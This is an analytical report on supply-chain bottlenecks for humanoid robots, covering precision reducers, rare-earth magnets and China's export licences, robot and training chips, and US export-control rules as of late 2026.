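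Planetary roller screws pose a similar problem. Every roller has to carry its share of the load, so the threads must match to within micrometres. Makers usually grind the threads after hardening the steel, and the grinding machines may be costly or hard to get. In September 2025 the American government began investigating whether imports of industrial machinery, including grinding equipment, threaten national security (The Body Problem, *Sinew*). Such an investigation can lead to tariffs. Chinese robotics firms say that their dependence on foreign machine tools constrains them (Cheung, 2025, *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*). McKinsey considers the risk of a bottleneck even greater for roller screws than for harmonic drives, because few companies make the screws, lead times are long and substitutes are limited.

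Calibration is the slow part of making six-axis force sensors, which measure push or pull in three directions and twisting about three axes. A force in one direction slightly disturbs the other readings, so the maker has to apply known forces to each sensor and work out a correction for it. McKinsey reports that little of this production is automated and that the car and consumer electronics industries have little capacity that could be used for it.

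McKinsey sorts components by how likely they are to run short. It also estimates each group's share of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

| Group | Share of parts cost | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Motors, standard bearings | Encoders | Harmonic drives, roller screws, magnets |
| Sensing | 10–20% | Cameras, lidar | Motion sensors | Force and touch sensors |
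| Computing and control | 10–15% | Power electronics | Some real-time controllers | Safety-certified control platform |
| Structure | 5–10% | – | – | – |
| Battery | 5–10% | Cells | – | – |

McKinsey sells advice to these suppliers, and its article presents nearly every bottleneck as a business opportunity. It also considers harmonic drives more exposed to supply constraints than cycloidal ones, whereas Epoch AI's figures give harmonic drives twice the ceiling. The rankings probably differ because Epoch AI measured present output, while McKinsey judged how easily output could grow.

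Denain and Rivière are more optimistic about that growth. They point out that reducers need accuracy in micrometres, while chips need nanometres, and that reducers don't require clean rooms. They add that Chinese suppliers invest aggressively, accept low margins and work close to their customers. New manufacturing methods may also help. Chen Xiangbin, who runs the German parts maker Schaeffler in China, says that the company now stamps one type of reducer that the industry normally makes by slowly machining metal (张, 2026, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*). Chen also says that a single robot joint still takes dozens of bolts to assemble, so a robot with 28 joints needs hundreds for its joints alone.

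### Suppliers wait for orders and buyers wait for lower prices

Even a supplier that knows how to expand may decide not to. According to McKinsey, orders are too small to justify dedicated production lines, but robots built without those lines are too expensive to attract large orders. It says the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, compared with a commonly cited long-term target of under $20,000. Robot makers could solve this problem by guaranteeing several years of orders, but they don't know when their robots will be good enough to sell in bulk. They also keep changing their designs, which could leave a supplier with the wrong tools.

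He Li, an investment manager whom 王 interviewed, advises suppliers to distinguish requests for samples and sales forecasts from firm orders, and to add capacity in stages. The Chinese car parts maker Fulin Precision is taking roughly this approach with a plant for electric robot joints in Mianyang, which it agreed to build in October 2026. The first phase will cost 250 million yuan (about $37 million) and should produce 2 million joints a year. The second phase depends on demand.

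At 28 joints per robot, the first phase could supply about 71,000 humanoids a year, more than the whole industry was shipping in early 2026. Output may fall short of planned capacity, and some of the joints may go into other machines. Still, the standoff does not seem to be stopping investment in China. The Chinese company Leaderdrive, for example, is building capacity for another million harmonic reducers a year. The standoff may be stronger in Japan, where 中财网 describes the leading reducer makers as cautious about expansion.

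### How long a factory takes

A new plant needs permits, a building, machines, trained workers and a period of trial production. Most documented timelines cover only some of these steps. The figures below come from Denain and Rivière, except those for the new suppliers, which come from Humanoid Guide.

| Case | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai | 8 months | Groundbreaking to trial production |
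| Usual new factory in China | 10–12 months | Construction |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | Construction |
| Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky | 8–10 months | Conversion to electric vehicles |
| New suppliers of humanoid motion parts | 6–36 months | Entry to first revenue |
| American synthetic rubber in the Second World War | 4 years | Building an industry from almost nothing |

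Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory in China to take 6 to 9 months to build with unlimited money and demand. The best way for an American company to come close to that speed is to convert an old car plant. Permits can delay a new site. *Announcing FAI's Physical Intelligence Project* (2026) names environmental permitting and land-use law as obstacles to robot factories, but doesn't estimate how many months they add. Its publisher, the Foundation for American Innovation, campaigns for lighter rules.

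Replacing a whole supply chain takes much longer than building one plant. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the American effort to expand domestic drone production, which began in 2020, is still incomplete, and that nobody currently makes humanoid actuators in the United States.

Final assembly may be easier to expand than parts production. A line in Foshan run by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision assembles one humanoid every 30 minutes and aims to make 10,000 a year, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. At that speed, it would reach its target by running about 14 hours a day if it has enough parts.

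Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. They base this on Agility's factory, RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year, and they assume it can reach 60% of that target. They estimate that RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at 500, making 10 million a year would take more than ten times as much space, so their estimate depends heavily on a production rate that Agility has not yet reached.

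Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies to see how much a sudden surge in demand can speed up production. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the surge began.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
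| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable. That range excludes the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones, although drones are the product in the table most like robots. Production of four-legged robots has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. With the speed-up, it would grow 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year, which they say means doubling every five to eight months. They expect production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots to double every 10 to 16 months.

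Suppose demand surges at the end of 2027, when makers are producing 200,000 humanoids a year. The historical growth rates would allow 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière's analysis gives lower numbers, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. For four-legged robots, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year.

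The plausible range for humanoids requires at least ten times as many reducers as are made today. Output would have to grow about 78% a year between 2026 and 2030 to reach that level, and Chinese factories recently achieved 44%. The lower range of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids is therefore a safer basis for planning, though it also assumes enormous demand.

### What it costs to avoid Chinese parts

A Western maker that can't or won't buy from China may find parts elsewhere, but at a much higher price. According to RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026), McKinsey cites an estimate that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) attributes nearly the same comparison to Morgan Stanley. If actuators make up 40% to 60% of the parts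 cost, as McKinsey estimates for humanoids in general, they would cost roughly $18,000 to $28,000 from China and $52,000 to $79,000 elsewhere.

Other estimates of the price difference vary widely. According to Humanoid Guide, Chinese suppliers of gears, screws and motors have a cost advantage of 30% to 70%, so parts from elsewhere cost about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much. The Optimus comparison of 2.8 times is near the top of that range. Beard (2026), testifying to Congress for an American robot maker, said that hardware from China is generally 5 to 10 times cheaper, but this claim was about hardware in general and was part of an appeal for government support.

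Smaller robots can cost far less than Optimus. Unitree sells its humanoids for about $25,000 on average with a gross margin of roughly 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). That implies that each one costs about $10,000 to make, including labour.

An Optimus without Chinese parts would cost an extra $85,000, or $4.25 an hour if the robot worked 4,000 hours a year for five years. A factory with high wages might accept that for a robot as fast and reliable as a person. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, the extra cost would be $8.50 for each hour of human work it replaced. Avoiding Chinese parts may therefore reduce robot sales more than it delays them.

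Europe is the obvious alternative source, since it makes 34% of the world's actuators, compared with 26% for China and 5% for American companies, according to Barclays figures in Semafor's *Trump’s tariff threats on Europe risk slowing US robotics* (2026). These figures probably include many actuators that don't suit humanoids, since Humanoid Guide puts China's share of humanoid joint module assembly at 55%. Barclays warned that American tariffs on European goods could raise costs and lengthen procurement.

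### Make, develop jointly or redesign

Many humanoid makers build their own joints because they can't buy suitable ones. Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes, and Agility started with standard motors but had to modify them heavily. Building joints in-house lets a company change its design quickly and keep it secret, but the company has to pay for the whole production line. McKinsey expects most makers to keep building their own joints until orders become predictable.

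A robot maker that develops a joint with a supplier shares the cost and gains the supplier's experience of mass production. McKinsey reports that one large automotive supplier, which it doesn't name, signed three such partnerships in five months and went from having no humanoid business to being a key actuator supplier in under two years. However, a supplier may not be able to reuse the work for another customer, because each robot needs different joints. Ready-made joints would avoid this problem, and more suppliers had begun to offer them by mid-2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025).

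Makers can also design robots that need fewer scarce parts. Simple grippers avoid the need for dozens of tiny gearboxes, and a robot with only rotating joints needs no roller screws. Quasi-direct drives reduce the need for precision reducers, but their larger motors can more than double the weight of magnets in each robot.

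## Getting rare-earth magnets

A humanoid has to carry its own motors, so their weight matters more than in a machine bolted to the floor. A heavy elbow motor needs a stronger, heavier shoulder motor to lift it. Neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, a type of rare-earth magnet, help keep both motors small. Ferrite, the cheap iron-based ceramic used in many loudspeakers, has only about a tenth of their magnetic strength, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare Earth Elements*.

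Neodymium and praseodymium, known as light rare earths, make up over a quarter of most NdFeB magnets by weight and give them their strength. A magnet that gets too hot can permanently lose some of its magnetism, and a robot's motors heat up even when it holds a heavy box still, because current keeps flowing through their coils. Adding small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, known as heavy rare earths, makes the magnet more resistant to heat but slightly weaker. Gram for gram, terbium is 2.5 times as effective as dysprosium but costs over four times as much, so manufacturers reserve it for motors that need both high torque and high heat resistance.

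Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate, because they are chemically so similar that a refinery may need hundreds of extraction stages to produce pure oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metal and alloy. A magnet factory then presses alloy powder into shape, bakes it into a solid (sintering), and machines, coats and magnetises it. The IEA gives China's share of each stage of production in 2024.

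| Stage | China's share | Main producers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mining of the four magnet rare earths | 60% | Myanmar, United States, Australia |
| Refining | 91% | Malaysia, United States |
| Sintered magnets | 94% | Japan, with about 5% |

China's share of mining is higher when all rare earths are counted. It produced 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69%, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026). Its share of refining has started to fall because of new output in the United States and Malaysia, and was 85% in 2025, according to Enlit's report on a later IEA study. The supply of heavy rare earths is the most concentrated. Myanmar and China together mine about 83% of them, and Myanmar has long sent its ore to China for refining.

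### How much a humanoid needs

In September 2026 Alden estimated how much of the world's supply a humanoid industry would use. Published estimates are 2 to 4.5 kilograms of NdFeB magnet per robot. Manufacturers grade magnets by the heat they can withstand, and Alden assumed an even mix of H grade, rated to 120°C, and SH grade, rated to 150°C.

According to the US Department of Energy, a kilogram of H-grade magnet contains 28 grams of dysprosium and a kilogram of SH-grade contains 42. Alden halves both figures because a newer manufacturing method often saves at least that much. The two grades then average 17.5 grams of dysprosium and about 283 grams of light rare earths per kilogram. A robot therefore contains 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium and 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of light rare earths.

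The world's supply of heavy magnet rare earths in 2024 was equivalent to 4.7 million kilograms of dysprosium, with each kilogram of terbium counted as 2.5. Bank of America's research institute projects ten million robots a year by 2035. At 57 grams per robot, the middle of the range, they would take about 12% of the 2024 supply each year. Goldman Sachs's base case of 1.4 million robots would take 1.7%.

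The magnet grade is the least certain assumption, because robot makers don't disclose it. Alden infers the grade from a motor whose coils can reach 155°C and whose magnets stay cooler. The next table shows how the result for ten million robots changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Dysprosium per robot | Share of world heavy supply |
|---|---|---|
| Alden's central case | 57 g | 12% |
| 2 kg of magnet per robot | 35 g | 7% |
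| 4.5 kg of magnet per robot | 79 g | 17% |
| One grade lower | as little as 28 g | 6% |
| One grade higher | up to 85 g | 18% |
| No saving from the newer method | 114 g | 24% |
| Same heavy content as in electric cars | 158 g | 34% |

Electric cars already use about 31% of the heavy rare-earth supply, as much as making 26 million humanoids a year would. Making 50,000 a year, roughly the rate in early 2026, takes less than three tonnes of dysprosium, or 0.06% of the supply. At 500,000 a year, a rate at which precision reducers could run short, the share would still be about 0.6%.

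Ten million robots would need about a tenth of the world's 2024 supply of light rare earths. Refiners outside China produce enough for about 8.5 million robots a year, but other industries also want that metal. World supply is therefore unlikely to limit humanoid production until makers build many millions a year.

A company may be unable to get magnets even when the world supply is large enough. A maker of 10,000 humanoids a year needs about 33 tonnes of magnets containing 570 kilograms of dysprosium, around 0.01% of world supply. China exported 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025, enough by weight for 17 million humanoids. But if the Chinese government refuses a licence for those 33 tonnes, the maker can't get them by paying more, and its supplier can't legally send them through a third country. In June 2026 China's commerce ministry encouraged people to report that practice, along with taking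 products apart to avoid the licence requirement, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

### China's export licences since April 2025

China had restricted rare-earth exports before. In 2010 it used quotas and licences, and prices rose as much as tenfold. It removed those controls after the World Trade Organization's dispute system ruled against them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), China banned exports of refining technology in 2023. The ban makes it harder for other countries to build their own refineries.

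On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for metals, compounds and magnets containing them. The commerce ministry decides case by case. A magnet needs a licence if it contains even a few grams of dysprosium. Neodymium, which makes up much more of the magnet, and praseodymium are not on the list.

Exports fell sharply in April and May 2025 and recovered over the following months as the ministry granted licences. This suggests that many buyers probably waited two or three months for approval, and some longer. The IEA describes "prolonged export-licensing delays", but the ministry said in December 2025 that it had approved all compliant civilian applications in a timely manner, according to a headline on Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Export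 totals can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show how many applicants were still waiting.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which added five more rare earths and a range of processing equipment to its export controls. The rules also required licences for foreign-made parts and assemblies that contained Chinese rare earths, even for sales within one foreign country, so a German company might have needed China's permission to sell a robot joint to a German customer.

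The part of the October rules that covered foreign-made goods never took effect. China suspended the rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

The April 2025 rules are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In December 2026 a foreign robot maker therefore still depends on a licence for any Chinese magnet containing dysprosium or terbium. A company that also supplies the American armed forces faces a further obstacle, because China still bans exports of dual-use items to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Buying complete motors or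 joints from China could avoid the magnet licence, but the joints may need their own export licence.

Access also varies by country, and a robot maker can lose its supply over a dispute unrelated to robots. China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but China limited sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan, according to *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026). In July it barred exports of dual-use items to 14 European organisations, including drone companies and universities, in response to European sanctions on Chinese firms. In October the commerce ministry offered to keep helping European buyers with rare-earth licences and asked Europe to help Chinese companies with theirs.

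### Effects on robot and car makers

In April 2025 Elon Musk said that China's block on magnet exports had affected production of Tesla's Optimus and that the company was seeking a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations*. This is direct evidence from a humanoid maker, but it doesn't show how many robots or months Tesla lost. Tom's Hardware reports that Tesla had made only several hundred prototypes by 2026. Magnet exports had recovered well before then, so a magnet shortage probably wasn't the main reason for the small number.

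The effect on car makers was more serious because they were already producing in volume. Some reduced production or temporarily closed plants, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The IEA also estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China, including over $3 trillion in the car industry, would be at risk if China applied the October rules in full and granted no licences.

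Higher prices matter much less than missed deliveries. Neodymium-praseodymium oxide rose from about $60,000 to over $120,000 a tonne between July 2025 and February 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The source prints these prices per kilogram, evidently by mistake. At Alden's middle estimate, the increase adds about $60 to the cost of a humanoid whose parts cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Japan's experience in 2026 is more worrying than the brief interruption of 2025. Its imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% in the first half of the year, according to a Global Times headline. Japan is the largest magnet producer outside China, so a shortage there also affects foreign companies that want an alternative to Chinese magnets.

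### Ways to need fewer Chinese magnets

The penalties in this table come mostly from Alden and the IEA. The dates are partly a matter of judgement, especially for iron nitride.

| Option | Penalty | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Less dysprosium in each magnet | Extra processing, or less heat resistance | Now, but new equipment outside China can take years to obtain |
| Higher gear ratios | More demand for precision reducers | Now, for new designs |
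| Ferrite magnets | Motors about 30% heavier, and larger | Magnets now, robots after a redesign |
| Iron nitride magnets | Limited heat resistance, unproven durability | Around 2030 at the earliest |
| Motors without magnets | More heat and battery drain | Now in some electric cars, unlikely in robots |
| Stockpiles | Money tied up in magnets that may not fit the next design | Within months, while exports continue |
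| New refineries and magnet plants | Higher costs than in China | A few now, but too few even in 2035 |
| New mines | High initial cost | Mid-2030s for projects announced now |

Alden's dysprosium saving comes from grain-boundary diffusion. The manufacturer coats a magnet with dysprosium and heats it, so that the dysprosium spreads along the boundaries between the magnet's tiny crystals, where it is most useful. The magnet still needs a licence because it contains dysprosium.

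A magnet with no heavy rare earths would avoid the April rules. The IEA places magnets with little or no heavy rare-earth content between pilot and commercial scale. They may suit robots better than cars, because robot magnets probably run cooler. Switching to them looks like the most useful change a robot maker could make soon, although China could add neodymium to its list and still makes nearly all the magnets.

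After April 2025, some magnet manufacturers replaced dysprosium and terbium with gadolinium or holmium. This is a poor long-term solution because gadolinium is on the April list, and holmium will need a licence if the October rules return in January.

Humanoids with high gear ratios need only about 2 kilograms of magnet each, which is Alden's lower figure, while those with quasi-direct drives need 4.5 kilograms. But the high-ratio designs also need more precision reducers, which may run short before magnets do.

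Alden thinks ferrite magnets could probably work in most joints, while the IEA calls them inefficient for compact motors. Both may be right, since the larger motors that ferrite requires could fit in a hip but not in a finger. Hands contain only a small share of a robot's magnets, so a maker could use much less NdFeB by keeping it only in the hands.

Iron nitride contains no rare earths and could in theory make magnets about as strong as NdFeB ones. The American company Niron Magnetics has begun building a factory for it in Minnesota, but the technology is still between laboratory and pilot scale. Motors can also be built without magnets, but they use current to create the whole magnetic field, so a robot would use more power to hold its arm still. A car's motor rarely has to hold a position. If car makers adopted motors without magnets, more magnets would be left for robots.

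Stockpiles are cheap compared with the losses they could prevent. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. The US government had no stockpile of heavy rare earths in February 2026, according to USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that a planned $12 billion American reserve of critical materials would last about 60 days.

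A robot maker can also keep its own stock of magnets. A company making 10,000 humanoids a year would need about eight tonnes for three months' supply. That might have covered most of the 2025 interruption, but it would not cover restrictions as long as Japan's. The company also has to buy the magnets before a dispute begins. Chris Berry, a commodities adviser interviewed by S&P Global, thinks Tesla and its competitors are probably either stockpiling or investing in ways to use fewer rare earths.

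New supply will take longest. Rare-earth mining projects take about eight years on average, according to the IEA. S&P Global gives 17.9 years for mines worldwide that opened between 2020 and 2024, but that figure isn't specific to rare earths. Serra Verde in Brazil is the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, according to Alden. It aims to extract 6,400 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year by the end of 2027, only some of which will be heavy rare earths.

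More mines won't help much without plants to process the ore. By 2035, planned refining capacity outside China will reach about two-thirds of expected mine output, and planned magnet production one-third, according to IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. New magnet plants opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025. If every announced project succeeds, factories outside China will make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035. Ten million humanoids would need 32,500 tonnes, more than half of that, and makers of cars and wind turbines will want the same magnets.

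Building robot joints domestically doesn't end dependence on China. Schaeffler makes actuators in Europe, but their magnets still contain material refined in China, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. The European Union wants no single outside country to supply more than 65% of its rare earths by 2030. Europe will probably miss that target because there are so few refineries and magnet plants outside China.

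## Getting chips and control computers

Robot makers buy only a tiny share of the world's chips, so their supply depends mostly on demand from data centres, phones and cars. Robots need chips for the onboard computer, which runs the AI model that turns camera images into movements, and for the small controllers that drive the joints and stop the robot when something goes wrong. Robot makers also need data-centre chips to train the AI model, and some companies use them to run part of it remotely.

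| Need | Main suppliers | Amount | Typical price | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board AI computer | Nvidia, with Qualcomm, AMD and Intel as alternatives | One or a few per robot | $1,000–5,000 | Available, but much dearer than in 2025 |
| Joint and safety controllers | Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments | About one per joint | A few dollars for the bare chip | No sign of a general shortage |
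| Data-centre chips | Nvidia, AMD, and Huawei in China | Hundreds or more per training run, shared by all robots | Tens of thousands of dollars | Short |

### The computer on board

Most humanoid makers use Nvidia's Jetson modules, small boards that combine a processor with memory. Nvidia says early adopters of the newest family, Jetson Thor, include Agility, Boston Dynamics, Figure and Amazon Robotics. The top module, the T5000, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws 40 to 130 watts, according to a listing by the distributor Arrow, *NVIDIA Jetson T5000 System on Modules*. At full power it would use 3% to 7% of a humanoid's battery each hour.

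Nvidia raised Jetson prices by 33% to 101% in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. These prices are for orders of at least 1,000 modules. The last column divides each increase by the module's memory.

| Module | Memory | Old price | New price | Increase per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | $16 |
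| Jetson T4000 | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | $16 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | $22 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | $25 |

Scarce memory is the likely cause of the increases, though Nvidia didn't explain them. The prices of the two Thor modules rose by the same amount per gigabyte of memory. Nvidia also blamed scarce memory when it raised the price of a small desktop AI computer by 18%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*. The price of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers, rose 50% to 55% in one quarter of 2026, according to Connect Tech, which builds equipment around Jetson modules. The company puts growth in DRAM supply for the whole year at only 16%. Data centres are buying much of that memory, and manufacturers earn more by selling to them.

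An extra $2,000 adds about 4% to the cost of a humanoid with $46,000 of parts, or ten cents an hour over 20,000 working hours. The increase matters more for cheap humanoids. A T5000 would cost about half of what Unitree spends to make an average robot, so a low-priced robot needs a smaller computer and has to run a smaller AI model.

The memory shortage has also led Nvidia to discontinue four families of Jetson computers earlier than planned. All four date from 2021 or earlier and use LPDDR4 memory, which has become scarce and expensive, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026). Connect Tech stopped accepting cancellations and returns on products that contain these modules, and set 1 July 2026 as its first deadline for final orders. A company that builds one of the modules into a warehouse robot has to buy several years' stock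 or redesign the robot around a newer computer. A redesign can require new software and safety tests, so it may take longer than waiting for a delivery.

There is less evidence about waiting times for Thor. Arrow lists the T5000 module as available to order by quote, while Notebookcheck found several developer kits unavailable in the United States in July. Kits are for engineers starting a project, so a shortage of them doesn't show how long a robot maker would wait for a thousand modules.

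Makers can cut the cost by choosing a module with less memory. Nvidia has announced cheaper Thor modules, including the T2000 with 16 gigabytes. Makers can also switch to suppliers such as AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which come up in *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, an online discussion among robot developers, although the developer who started it considers Jetson's software the most mature. According to IDC, Tesla designs its own AI chips for Optimus, and both TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and Samsung's Texas plant make them. Designing its own chips protects Tesla from Nvidia's prices, but it is still exposed to the price of memory.

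### What a million humanoids would need

Building a million humanoids a year, about twenty times the rate of early 2026, would take a million T5000s if each robot used one. The closest product with known volumes is Blackwell, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the same generation. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors in four quarters. A million T5000s would equal 17% of that number but less than 4% of the computing power, because each Blackwell processor is roughly five times as fast.

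The robots would also need 128 million gigabytes of memory. Phones use the same family of low-power memory, and companies sell over a billion phones a year. At 8 gigabytes each, those phones use at least 8 billion gigabytes, so the robots would need at most 1.6% as much.

Thor modules compete with data-centre products for TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines and for memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's exposure to Asian supply chains for components hits 90%*. But they don't need CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a processor to stacks of very fast memory and is the main bottleneck for data-centre chips. A million humanoids a year would therefore need a noticeable but manageable share of chip production, and precision reducers would probably run short before chips did.

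### Controllers for joints and safety

Each joint needs a controller that reads the joint's position and adjusts the motor's current, often a thousand or more times a second. McKinsey says most robot makers combine automotive-grade microcontrollers (small, simple chips that each do one job) with industrial motor controllers from specialists such as Elmo, Novanta and Synapticon. Other controllers check for faults and can stop the robot.

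A million humanoids with 40 controllers each would need 40 million microcontrollers, well under 1% of the tens of billions the world makes each year. But a shortage of even cheap chips can stop production. In 2021, a microcontroller shortage forced car makers to close plants temporarily. A robot maker can protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping a year's stock. For a company making 10,000 robots a year, that would cost $2 million at $5 per chip.

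### Data-centre chips for training

The number of training chips a company needs depends on the size of its AI model and how often it retrains the model, and hardly at all on how many robots it sells. Nvidia used roughly 50,000 hours of H100 chip time to train the first version of GR00T, its AI model for humanoids. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour, that would cost $150,000. Newer models can need far more chip time, but many robot companies can rent the chips.

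Data-centre chips are scarcer than robot computers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that making 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for China could delay about 75,000 of its newer B200s, because both use the same fast memory. Many Nvidia AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). More expensive or delayed training slows improvements in robots' abilities, but it doesn't hold up robots that can already do their job.

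Running the model in a data centre could reduce the need for expensive on-board computers. This works for decisions that can wait a moment, such as which shelf to clear next. The robot still needs its own computer to keep its balance, because a network delay of a fraction of a second could make it fall.

### What US export rules allow in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips, and its rules treat robot computers very differently from training chips.

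| What a Chinese robot maker might want | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jetson Thor modules | Generally no licence for civilian buyers |
| H200-class training chips | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Faster training chips, such as the B200 | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Its own advanced chip, made by TSMC or Samsung | Licence now harder to avoid |
| Large-scale use of advanced chips in a data centre abroad | The data centre's chips now need a licence |

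Arrow lists the T5000 in export class 5A992.c. According to Lenovo's *Export classification notice*, companies can re-export products in this class to all but a short list of embargoed countries. China isn't on that list, though military users and companies on US blacklists face further restrictions. In June 2026 Nvidia and Unitree announced a research system that combines Unitree's H2 humanoid with Jetson Thor, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). The announcement is consistent with the export class allowing sales to China, but it doesn't prove that Unitree can get Thor in bulk, because the system is for institutions such as Stanford University.

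Thor is not far below the performance limit for tighter export controls. BIS measures total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion four-bit operations per second for the T5000, but that figure includes a speed-up from skipping zeros, which TPP excludes. Without it, the speed is half as high, so the TPP is 1,035 × 4 = 4,140. The limit for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres is 4,800. A successor 16% faster would reach it, and Chinese makers might then need a licence to buy that successor, whereas they can buy Thor without one.

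Training chips score much higher on total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Until January 2026, BIS refused nearly all applications to export chips like the H200 to China. It then began to judge them individually. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An American laboratory must test the shipment, exports must not delay American orders, and sales to China can't exceed half of the product's American sales.

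Even with permission, Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China in late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Chinese policy may be part of the reason. Beijing was encouraging companies to avoid American chips where possible, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

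Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, because BIS had long held that access through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley traces that position to 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed it with a new rule on 19 November 2026, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026).

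The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January, and BIS may revise the rule.

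A robot maker could do a lot below that threshold. With 700 H200s, it could repeat the original GR00T training in about three days. But the threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so a small robotics company could lose access because a large internet company rents capacity in the same data centre.

### What Chinese makers use instead

Some Chinese companies design their own robot computers. The car maker XPeng puts three of its own Turing chips in its humanoid, Iron. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's for training AI models. CSIS cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic products will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

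The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a designer it hasn't approved is an AI chip for data centres. Some Chinese designers used to overcome this presumption by having an independent packaging or testing company confirm that the chip was not controlled. The new rule restricts that route. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises press reports that Samsung and TSMC have told Chinese customers they will hold back some chips until Washington grants licences. The extent of the halt is unconfirmed.

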